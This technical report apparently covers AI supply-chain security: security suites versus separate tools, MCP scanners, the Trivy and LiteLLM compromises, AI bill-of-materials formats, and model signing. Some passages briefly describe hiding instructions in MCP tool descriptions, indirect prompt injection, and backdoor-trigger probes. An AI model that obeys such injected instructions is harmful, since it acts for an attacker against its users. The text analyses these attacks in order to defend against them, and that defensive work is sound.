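If a suite uses one detection method everywhere, its tests can also miss its filter's mistakes. Suppose 100 attacks in a test produce harmful replies, and the filter blocks 90 of them. If the attack tester judges replies with the same classifier as the filter, it will label the other ten harmless, and the report will show no successful attacks. A judge from another supplier might catch some of the ten.

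A shared console also does not help with files or clouds that the underlying tools do not support, such as the two malicious Skops files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe".

### A threat list written by the seller

Suppliers also publish threat lists, which can influence what buyers consider full coverage. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, present Cisco's list as an answer to fragmented guidance. They argue that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the field. Cisco's main list has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Separate lists cover 22 supply-chain threats, 14 MCP threats and 25 kinds of harmful content.

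The report's comparison with other frameworks is less useful than its lists. Chang and colleagues rate Cisco's framework and four alternatives on seven dimensions. Cisco's gets "Yes" on all seven, while the alternatives together get only three "Yes" ratings out of 28. But most of the dimensions restate Cisco's design goals, such as covering several media and combining security threats with harmful content. They also treat ATLAS's reliance on documented attacks as a limitation, but a buyer with a small budget might prefer a list of attacks that have happened.

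A buyer cannot tell from the framework which threats Cisco's products address. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the first release does not fully map attacker objectives to security controls. They list training-data poisoning as a threat, but their examples of data security are protecting the documents a model searches and preventing leaks. Some codes are also inconsistent. OB-005 means "System Manipulation" in the main text and "Persistence" in the appendix, so two teams that exchange only the code could mean different attacks.

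Chang and colleagues call for shared catalogues of controls, standard tests that let buyers compare suppliers, and common formats for exchanging threat information. They do not claim that a closed suite would solve fragmentation.

Even when a supplier has a tool for a threat on its list, the tool may detect little. Cisco's MCP scanner reads the tool descriptions that a server provides. An agent's model uses these descriptions to choose a tool, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that the scanner had a recall of 15.9% and a false-positive rate of 16.3% in a test on about 1,900 agent sessions. Because these rates are nearly equal, an alarm gave essentially no information about whether a session was malicious.

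The scanner might do better with all its features, because the researchers used only its fixed text patterns and switched off its language-model analysis. Some attacks changed a tool's program but not its description, so a scanner that reads only descriptions could not have found them. The researchers also compared the scanner with their own detectors. But a company that kept the scanner offline to protect its data might well use the same limited setup.

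### Five tools and 38 threats

A mix of tools can have large gaps too. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use MCP and records which of these threats five security tools from different makers cover.

| Tool | Type | Threats covered (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI MCP Scanner | Scanner | 4 |
| MCP-Scan | Scanner and runtime proxy | 4 |
| Akto MCP Proxy | Runtime proxy | 4 |
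| Promptfoo MCP Proxy | Runtime proxy | 3 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Scanner | 2 |

Together, the five tools cover ten of the 38 threats, or 26%, according to the table by Shen and colleagues. They write that the tools cover at most 18, but the individual totals add up to only 17, and that sum counts some threats more than once. Three of the tools cover command injection, but none covers indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in a document or web page. This is one of the most important threats on the list for the support company.

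Shen and colleagues made this desk comparison using their own threat list. They describe no tests of the tools and give no rule for deciding when a tool covers a threat, so the results don't measure detection rates. Some of the judgements also look harsh. For example, they say that no tool addresses the lack of records of agent activity, but they describe Promptfoo's proxy as offering monitoring and recommend a proxy or gateway that logs every tool call as the remedy. The totals depend on how finely the list divides threats, so 26% is a poor estimate of how much protection the tools provide.

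### When the scanner is the way in

Security tools are attractive targets because they run inside the pipeline, often with access to passwords and keys. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner that finds known vulnerabilities in software. Its maker describes the attack in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026):

1. In late February, the attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's automated build system on GitHub, a code-hosting service.
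2. On 1 March, the Trivy team replaced its credentials but missed some that the attackers could still use.
3. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version tags for the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines.
4. Pipelines that used the altered component ran the attackers' code, which collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets. It then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

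The third step worked because a version tag is a movable label. A pipeline that referenced an old, trusted version by its tag received the attackers' code instead.

One victim was LiteLLM, an AI gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 language models. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and that all the build steps shared an environment containing long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe the compromised scanner gave attackers those credentials. On 24 March, two versions of LiteLLM containing malware appeared on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages.

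PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms the link to Trivy and records more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes, but PyPI's longer window is more plausible because, at LiteLLM's usual rate of 15–20 million installations a week, 40 minutes would account for at most about 80,000 downloads across all versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

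The Trivy compromise also affected organisations outside the software industry. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, says attackers used it to obtain a European Commission cloud key. Data from at least 29 other EU bodies may be affected. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) gives strong but circumstantial evidence for the link to Trivy: the Commission was using a compromised version, the intrusion began on 19 March, and the attackers misused cloud credentials.

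Suite suppliers may be victims too. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer that attackers used credentials from the Trivy compromise to copy more than 300 Cisco code repositories. SC Media adds that these reportedly included code for AI Defense. As of 8 April, Hartman had listed no public statement from Cisco, so this case is much less certain than LiteLLM's.

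Aqua Security found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems, and they use a copy of Trivy that lags behind the public version and goes through a security review. This is the supplier's own account, but a delay and a review are plausible advantages of a paid suite over a free tool that updates itself.

LiteLLM was compromised again in October, this time not through a security scanner. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October, an attacker used the key to reach an internal system and steal a token with full control of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then published a malicious release through LiteLLM's pipeline. Trivy was also compromised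 after staff discovered a leak but did not disable every exposed credential.

A security tool can also expose secrets without an attacker's help. LiteLLM reported in March that when a customer's own filter returned the whole request, the gateway could copy API keys into its logs in plain text. Administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read the keys. The support company should check what its filters write to the logs as well as what they block.

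### Does a mixture reduce the risk?

A mixture of tools gives attackers more entry points, but the harm depends largely on what each tool can reach. If each tool independently has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one of six is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. If all six share the same credentials, as the steps in LiteLLM's pipeline did, compromising any one of them exposes everything.

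Now suppose each tool can reach only its own sixth of the credentials. The chance of an incident is still 5.9%, but the expected share of credentials exposed in a year is 1% (6 × 1% × 1/6). A suite with a 1% chance of compromise and access to every credential has the same expected share, but its incidents are rarer and larger.

Both calculations simplify the choice. A suite may combine several acquired products, each with its own libraries and build system, so it could be more likely to be compromised than a single tool. Separate tools may also be compromised together, because attackers can reuse the same methods. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that four days after the malicious Trivy release, attackers used the same infrastructure against KICS, a scanner from another company, Checkmarx.

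The company can reduce the risk whichever option it chooses. Scanners should run in an environment without release credentials, and the pipeline should identify each tool by a digest or full commit identifier instead of a version tag. PyPI recommends waiting before installing new package releases, for example for three days. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions from March, which PyPI blocked within hours, but it would not have protected pipelines that relied on Trivy's old tags. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises letting security updates through sooner.

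A suite makes the most sense for the support company in deployment and monitoring, where joined records help staff investigate a suspicious refund. A separate attack tester could use a different judge to check the suite's filter. The company still has to set its own refund limit, since no supplier can decide how much the company is willing to lose.

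## How do bills of materials describe models and datasets?

The support company's security tools all have to refer to the same base model, tickets and fine-tuned weights, whether it buys them as a suite or separately. An AI-BOM lists these items in a form that programs can read and search.

The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and OWASP runs CycloneDX. Both formats originally described ordinary software and later gained fields for models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities in automated pipelines.

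### CycloneDX: components, with a model card for each model

A CycloneDX file is mainly a list of components. A component can be a library, a file, a dataset or a model, and it has a type, a name and usually a version and an identifier. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, explains how to describe a model this way. The entry for the fine-tuned assistant might look like this, with most fields left out and the digests shortened:

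```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "support-assistant",
      "version": "2",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "open-base-model",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b40a..." }]
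        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-generation",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "tickets-v3" }]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "tickets-v3",
    "name": "support-tickets",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e95d..." }]
  }]
}
```

The component under `metadata` is the subject of the file. Its `pedigree` names the base model. Its model card holds model-specific information, which can include the task, datasets, test results, intended users, technical limitations and ethical risks.

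The tickets have their own component, which the model card references as `tickets-v3`. The guide recommends a separate component for most security work because it can have its own digest, origin and history. A publisher can also describe a dataset briefly inside the model card, which suits data that is hard to reference on its own, such as a filtered subset of private records.

A model on a hub is usually a folder of files. The guide lists each file as a component and adds a declaration that the list is complete. Its example for Qwen-7B, an open-weight language model, includes a Python file as well as the weights, so a security team can see there is code to check. If a folder holds several quantized versions of the same weights, each version gets its own component, so a test result can refer to the version the tester ran.

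CycloneDX offers properties, which are name-value pairs, for facts that have no dedicated field. The guide uses them for the number of parameters, the quantization and the longest input the model supports. Anyone can add a property, but other software can use it only if the developers of that software know what the name means.

A file can follow the format and still be wrong. The guide gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval should contain the score, and with about 14,000 questions it would run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. Somebody seems to have read "95% ± 0.72" as a range around 95. A format check would accept this entry because every number is in a permitted place.

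### SPDX: elements joined by relationships

In SPDX 3, each model, dataset, file or person is an element, and relationships of various types join the elements together. The fields come in groups called profiles. The Core profile defines the basic elements, other profiles cover software and licences, and the AI and Dataset profiles add fields for models and data. Here is a similarly shortened description of the assistant:

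```json
"@graph": [
  { "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:assistant",
    "name": "support-assistant",
    "software_packageVersion": "2",
    "verifiedUsing": [{ "type": "Hash",
      "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "7c1e..." }] },
  { "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:base",
    "name": "open-base-model" },
  { "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:tickets",
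    "name": "support-tickets",
    "dataset_datasetType": ["text"],
    "dataset_hasSensitivePersonalInformation": "yes" },
  { "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:link-1",
    "from": "urn:example:assistant",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": ["urn:example:tickets"] },
  { "type": "Relationship",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:link-2",
    "from": "urn:example:assistant",
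    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": ["urn:example:base"] }
]
```

CycloneDX puts the link to the base model inside the assistant's description, while SPDX makes it a separate element with its own identifier and a record of who created the link. With SPDX, a researcher who discovers that one published model descends from another can therefore publish that relationship without editing anyone else's file, though readers have to decide whether they trust the researcher.

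The Dataset profile has fields for the data's collection process, its known biases and any anonymisation method. The AI profile's fields include the type of model, its limitations and the energy used to train it.

### How a working group chose the SPDX fields

Rajbahadur and colleagues took part in designing these profiles. The working group formed in 2021 and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, but only 20 had attended more than six.

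The group considered 103 possible fields and kept the 36 that were relevant, that could be represented and that the members agreed were necessary. The AI profile has 20 and the Dataset profile has 18, so two presumably belong to both. Five of the AI fields and six of the Dataset fields are mandatory.

The group cut so many fields because practitioners objected to the early drafts. Most organisations do not keep such detailed records, and the group preferred a short list that people would use. For example, it created one field for known biases instead of one for every possible kind. After someone at a conference asked how software would search the energy figures, the group also replaced free text with structured values. A year of public review followed, and SPDX 3.0 came out in April 2024.

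To check the profiles, Rajbahadur and colleagues matched the fields to 13 of the 14 items of information required by two articles of the EU's AI Act, and to all 46 requirements they extracted from eight earlier studies. They also interviewed ten practitioners from outside the group before the final release. The profiles could represent everything the practitioners wanted except configuration and deployment details, which the group had postponed.

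These checks show that SPDX has a place for most of the information, but not that publishers will supply it. People involved in the design did much of the matching, and outside reviewers said they would need more time for a line-by-line check. Some matches rely on general text fields, which can hold almost anything but are hard for software to use.

In a trial at a large software company, the SPDX fields could supply every answer in the company's ethics and legal checklists. But when its staff tried to describe other companies' models automatically, they could fill only 40% of the fields from public sources. The support company would have the same problem with its base model.

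### Current versions

Ecma International, a standards body, published CycloneDX 1.7 as the second edition of its ECMA-424 standard in December 2025. The standard, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (Ecma International, 2025), covers machine-learning models, claims about conformance, and the evidence for those claims. OWASP also added citations in version 1.7, which record where information came from and who is responsible for it. If one tool fills in the assistant's licence and another adds its test scores, a reader can see which tool supplied each.

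OWASP announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December, but had apparently not released it by early December. The planned format would record each conclusion with the technique and tool used to reach it, a level of confidence, the location of the evidence, a time and a responsible party. A supplier and an independent auditor could record opposite conclusions in the same file, each with its own evidence. The format would also describe what an agent is allowed to do and what it has done. For example, the support company could record the assistant's refund limit beside the refunds it issued.

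SPDX is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but the ISO edition predates the AI and Dataset profiles. In autumn 2025, Rajbahadur and colleagues were preparing to submit SPDX 3.0 to ISO and working on a release candidate for version 3.1. They wanted to add fields for an agent's identity and abilities, the material a model retrieves while answering, and the model's fine-tuning history. They consider these additions urgent because the 3.0 profiles suit traditional models better than systems built on large language models. Version 3.1 may have come out since then, which is worth checking before choosing a format.

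The company should also find out which versions its tools can read and write. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that few practical tools can yet generate AI-BOMs with the SPDX 3.0 profiles. It presents one that can, which users can extend with plug-ins for different machine-learning frameworks. OWASP counts more than 300 tools that support CycloneDX, although many probably handle only ordinary software.

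### How complete are generated AI-BOMs?

Few publishers will write an AI-BOM by hand, so a company may have to generate one from whatever the publisher has put on a hub. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) did this for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using OWASP's AIBOM Generator. The generator takes a model's name, collects the available information and writes a CycloneDX file. It also scores each file's completeness out of 100, and the average score was 54.31.

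The generator calculates the score by multiplying the share of fields present in each of five categories by that category's weight. The table applies these weights to the average shares that Erfan and colleagues report.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic description of the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
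| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

The generator then reduces the total if too many fields are missing. It takes off 10% if two or three "critical" fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. It also takes off 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing. A 5% penalty on 57.00 gives 54.15, which is close to the reported average, so nearly every file probably received only that penalty.

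The average score of 54 overstates how informative the files are. The required fields include the name of the format, its version and a serial number, which the generator can fill in without any information about the model. Almost every file had the same two of the five fields in the metadata category. These two categories therefore gave nearly every model 28 points before penalties, and no model scored below 46.60.

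The individual fields are more useful than the score for judging what a buyer would learn. About 73% of the files had a licence and 39% named a dataset. Only 17% described technical limitations, and 10% had a safety assessment. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The same tool generated and scored the files, so a low score could mean either that the publisher didn't supply the information or that the generator failed to find it. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were missing from all 97,940 files. It is unlikely that none of the publishers described an intended use, so the generator probably failed to extract it.

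The checklist may also be a poor match for CycloneDX. It lists `informationAboutTraining` and `modelExplainability`, which are field names from SPDX's AI profile. It also lists `metric`, while CycloneDX puts test results under `performanceMetrics`. A good CycloneDX file might therefore lose points even though its information is in the correct fields.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods may affect the results. They inspected 100 files by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the generator's scores correctly. To distinguish facts the generator missed from facts the model pages never contained, someone would have to read a sample of the original pages, note which facts they contain and count how many reach the AI-BOM.

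Publishers are responsible for some of the gaps. Among files for models with both a linked research paper and a declared dataset, 49% described the model's technical limitations, compared with 7% for models with neither. The same generator produced both groups of files, so it is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

A training platform like AIBoMGen does not depend on what a publisher later writes on a web page, but the support company's base model was almost certainly not trained on such a platform.

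### Why a list of ingredients was not enough

A team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory found in three pilot projects that even a complete AI-BOM may contain little information about security. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's plans changed.

The first pilot used a very detailed AI-BOM with ten categories, from training data to ethical risks. Filling it in by hand took too much work to do for many models, and many entries were publishers' statements that nobody could check.

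They then tried the AI-BOM on the laboratory's internal platform for language models and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that the publisher had never released. The team concluded that each question should address a particular threat and have a verifiable answer, such as a file's digest.

Their main objection was that an AI-BOM lists the parts of a system but not how those parts combine to create a vulnerability. For example, the support assistant's AI-BOM could correctly list the language model and the refund tool without showing that a sentence in a customer's ticket can trigger a refund.

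For the third pilot, the team built AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), which runs checks on a model and records the results. It has 41 fields:

| Category | Fields | Mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | 5 | The digest of every file |
| Packaging and serialization safety | 10 | 3 | Which files the loader blocked, and why |
| Structure and adapters | 8 | 0 | How the publisher quantized the model |
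| Runtime probes | 8 | 0 | How often possible backdoor triggers worked |
| Evaluation and disclosure | 5 | 0 | Benchmark results |

The team tested AIRS on a quantized version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The loader accepted an intact safetensors file, blocked a file in PyTorch's pickle-based format, and rejected a safetensors file in which the team had changed one byte. The loader behaved as expected, but three files are enough only to show that the mechanism works.

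The runtime probes gave much weaker evidence. One probe, which tried to detect whether a model had seen certain texts during training, had a recall of 50% at a 5% false-positive rate. In a control run with nothing to detect, its recall was 26.7%, when it should have been about 5%. The test had just 30 items, so chance could explain much of the result. Nathanson and colleagues accept that such probes are useful for deciding what to examine further, not for certifying a model.

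None of the runtime probes in AIRS is mandatory, so a model with a backdoor could meet every mandatory requirement. AIRS also covers only the model itself, so it would not test the support company's refund tool. It therefore deals better with unverifiable statements than with parts that are dangerous in combination.

### Does CycloneDX really lack these fields?

In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared AIRS with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. They reported strong overlap with SPDX in some areas and minimal overlap with CycloneDX, so they chose SPDX as the main export format for their results.

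Their own table shows a smaller difference. It covers 26 of the 41 fields and finds a counterpart for nine in SPDX and seven in CycloneDX. Some of the individual ratings are also doubtful:

| AIRS field | Rated as present in SPDX 3.0 | Rated as present in CycloneDX 1.6 | What the formats offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | No | CycloneDX lists it under `pedigree` |
| Benchmark summary and metrics | Yes | No | CycloneDX has `performanceMetrics` in its model card |
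| Evaluation datasets | Yes | No | A CycloneDX model card can list them |
| File digests | No | Yes | SPDX elements can have digests too |
| Lists of files and binaries | No | Yes | SPDX can describe each file as an element |
| Quantization | No | No | CycloneDX can store it as a property |
| Loader results and backdoor tests | No | No | Neither format has a dedicated field |

CycloneDX has supported models since version 1.5, so the comparison should have included these features for 1.6. If we count the features in the first five rows, SPDX covers 12 of the 26 fields and CycloneDX covers 11, so the comparison is a poor reason to prefer SPDX.

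Its more important finding still holds, because neither format has dedicated fields for loader results, backdoor tests or the adapters that people attach to a model. CycloneDX does offer a general alternative in attestations, which its *Releases* lists among the additions in version 1.6. OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.6 released* announced a separate guide to attestations. With an attestation, the support company could state the requirement that its loader reject pickle files, claim that the loader meets it and attach the log as evidence.

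Another program could find a test log attached to a CycloneDX file but might not be able to interpret it. Two tools could compare a backdoor test's success rate directly if it had a dedicated field, but with a general attachment their developers first have to agree on what the file contains. Whether CycloneDX supports such evidence therefore depends on whether the user only needs to attach results or also needs tools to compare them directly.

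### Adding fields to an existing format

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds fields to CycloneDX 1.5 for secure environments where researchers analyse sensitive data, such as health records. Several of these fields, including those for the model's digest and the source of its training data, have close equivalents in standard CycloneDX. More distinctive additions include a field for the settings and hardware the model ran with and another for the digests of the tables, plots or predictions it produced.

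With these fields, an auditor could connect a published result to the exact model and settings that produced it. The team tested the approach in a simulated environment on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, and reports 98.7% fidelity in reproducing results. The support company might also want to know which version of its assistant approved a refund. An AI-BOM is poorly suited to recording thousands of refunds a month, but a log entry for each refund could identify the version by including the model's digest.

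A private extension also helps only recipients whose software can read it. For an attack test or a poisoning screen, the company can keep the report in the tool's own format and list the report's address and digest in the AI-BOM. Any recipient can then confirm that they have the right report, even if their software can't read it.

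## How can a claim about a model be signed and checked?

Listing a report's digest in the AI-BOM protects the report only if nobody can alter the AI-BOM, so somebody has to sign the AI-BOM. Signing also works for a model, a test result or a record of a training run.

### One list for a folder of files

Besides the weights, a language model's folder holds configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the configuration from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign a single list covering the whole folder.

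The open-source library model-signing creates this list by computing a SHA-256 digest for each file. Hashing time is proportional to model size, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, so the library can also split large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel. As with a dataset of many files, the library then hashes these digests together into a single root digest for the whole model.

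The root digest depends on the settings, so two people who hash the same model, one by whole files and the other by pieces, will get different root digests. The library skips files that belong to Git, and the signer can exclude others, such as a README. Anyone can change an excluded file without invalidating the signature, so a recipient should check that no code the model needs was excluded.

### The statement and its envelope

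The library puts the list into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for attestations about software. For the support company's fine-tuned assistant, the statement might look like this, with shortened digests:

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "support-assistant",
    "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://model_signing/signature/v1.0",
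  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256" },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "3f90..." },
      { "name": "model.safetensors", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "a6d2..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "51bc..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

It has four parts:

- The statement type, `_type`, gives the version of the in-toto format.
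- The subject identifies the artifact, here by the root digest.
- The predicate type tells a program what kind of claim follows.
- The predicate contains the claim, which in this case is the list of files.

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match subjects only by digest, so renaming the model does not affect matching. But a scanner's report on `model.safetensors` would have a6d2 as its subject, and a program that compares only subjects would not connect that report to this statement, although both describe the same model. A subject can have several digests from different hash functions, and one match is enough. Verifiers should therefore ignore digests from obsolete functions, because an attacker may be able to make a second file with the same digest.

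Other claims can use the same structure with a different predicate. A bill of materials and a record of how the model was built can both be in-toto statements, as ralphbean notes in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the library's project page.

The signature goes in an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope):

```json
{
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
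  "payload": "eyJfdHlwZSI6...",
  "signatures": [{ "sig": "MEUCIQ..." }]
}
```

The payload is the statement, encoded as plain text. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* documents the same fields for that company's own evidence records. The signature covers the payload's type as well as its content. If the statement is 612 bytes long, the signer signs this text:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 612 {"_type": ...}
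```

The numbers are the lengths of the type and the statement, so nobody can move the boundary between them. If the signature did not cover the type, an attacker could present a document the company had signed for one purpose to a program that reads the same bytes differently. The envelope also keeps the exact bytes the signer signed, so a verifier does not have to reproduce the original spacing or field order.

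The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate. The bundle is a separate file, so the publisher can sign a model in any format without changing the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the complete format, called OMS.

### Checking the signature

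Suppose a server is about to load the assistant. It checks the signature as follows:

1. It opens the bundle and checks that the key or certificate comes from a source it trusts.
2. It compares the signer's identity with the one it expects.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the envelope and checks the signature.
4. It reads the list of files and the hashing settings from the statement.
5. It hashes the files on its own disk with the same settings.
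6. It compares the new digests with the signed list and the new root digest with the subject.

If someone has swapped the weights, the signature still passes the third step because the statement has not changed, but the sixth step fails. A missing file also makes verification fail, as Red Hat's engineers showed when they signed IBM's Granite 3.2 model and then deleted `config.json`.

The second step is easy to neglect. Anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid signature, so the server must be configured to accept only the expected signer's signature. In hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, the signer logs in through GitHub, and verification fails if the recipient specifies Google as the login provider.

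### Tying a signature to an identity

A signer who uses one private key for years has to protect it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by creating a new key for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing library, which uses this method by default. If Maria signs the assistant for the support company, the process is:

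1. Her signing tool creates a pair of keys and asks her to log in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. The login provider issues a token that identifies her account.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to her account. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the statement and discards the private key.
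5. The tool records the signature in Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can delete or change an entry unnoticed.

A customer who checks the signature a month later will find that the certificate has expired. The customer can still rely on the signature, because a trusted timestamp shows that Maria signed while the certificate was valid.

The log also helps Maria find signatures she did not make. If an attacker takes over her account and signs a model, the signature appears in the log under her identity. Red Hat's *rh model signing* recommends that signers watch the log for such signatures. But until Maria notices, customers who check the attacker's model will see a valid signature.

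Google (2025) presents the log as a protection against a publisher who gives different models to different users. A publisher can still sign two models, but the log makes both signatures public, so someone who compares the entries can discover that there are two.

A public log also shows who signed and when, which a company may not want to disclose. The company can instead run a private Sigstore service or sign with an ordinary key or certificate, but outsiders then have no public log to check.

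The signer can be an automated workflow instead of a person. The support company could accept only models signed by its release workflow, so a model signed from an employee's laptop would fail. This check doesn't help if an attacker controls the workflow. In October 2026, in a second LiteLLM compromise separate from the one in March, the attacker published a malicious release through the project's own pipeline. If that pipeline had signed its releases, the malicious one would probably have had a valid signature too.

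### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the model is safe or that any other claim in the statement is true.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, illustrates the difference with the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which the malicious update had a valid signature. It argues that users should therefore scan signed models as well.

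*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), cites SolarWinds as an example of leaked signing keys. The example fits poorly because the attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building the product, and the company's normal process then signed it. Short-lived certificates would not have prevented that.

CoSAI's main proposal is more useful. A producer makes signed claims, and each consumer decides which producers to believe. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and consumers can trust that producer less in future. CoSAI proposes three kinds of claim, which differ in how easily an outsider can check them:

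| Kind of claim | Example from the support assistant | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model has the root digest 7c1e | Hash the files |
| Provenance | The company made it from base model b40a and ticket dataset e95d | Usually by trusting whoever observed the training run |
| Property | It resisted 97 of 100 attack prompts | Repeat the test, if the model and prompts are available |

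Integrity claims require the least trust. A signature adds little to a property claim if the signer ran the test badly, but it stops the signer from later denying that they published the score.

### Three stages of adoption

CoSAI suggests that organisations adopt signing in stages. At level 1, they treat a model as an opaque set of files and sign it. At level 2, they link signatures, so that a fine-tuned model's record leads back to the signed base model. At level 3, they add structured claims about training, tests and compliance, which software can check against the organisation's rules.

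The support company would benefit greatly from level 1 alone, because a signature check prevents someone from swapping the weights before release. CoSAI recommends signing the model on publication and also as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it in between. It recommends checking the signature as close as possible to when the model is loaded. If the company also checks the base model just before each retraining, it can stop the insider in OpenSSF's scenario who swaps the starting weights.

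For level 3, ralphbean describes in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* how several parties could add claims to a model on its way to production. The producer signs the model and adds a provenance record. When a company downloads the model, its security team adds a statement that it has checked the signature and provenance record, and a quality team adds its test results. The subject of every statement is the same root digest, and the production server looks for the statements it requires before it loads the model. If the producer's signature also covers the files that contain other statements, deleting one of those files breaks the signature.

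Signing protects users from a model altered by a malicious distributor only if they always check for the right signer, so CoSAI goes too far in saying that signing completely eliminates this risk. A distributor can also supply an older version with a known flaw, and its signature will be valid. CoSAI's recommendation of OMS over the alternatives is not independent, because its paper and the introduction to OMS share contributors, including Maruseac.

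### Does a training run fit SLSA?

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build platform protects its provenance records. Level 0 provides no guarantees. The table applies the other build levels to the company's fine-tuning run.

| Build level | Requirement | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | A training script that writes down its inputs, settings and outputs |
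| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | A training service, not an employee's laptop, that signs the record |
| 3 | The platform isolates each run and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Training code that cannot read the key or influence another job |

SLSA's record of a build fits a training run fairly well. It is an in-toto statement whose subject is the build's output, here the fine-tuned model. The predicate has fields for the type of build, the settings, the inputs and the platform. The company could list the digests of its base model, tickets and training program as inputs. AIBoMGen's ban on developers' own scripts is a strict way to meet part of the requirement for SLSA level 3.

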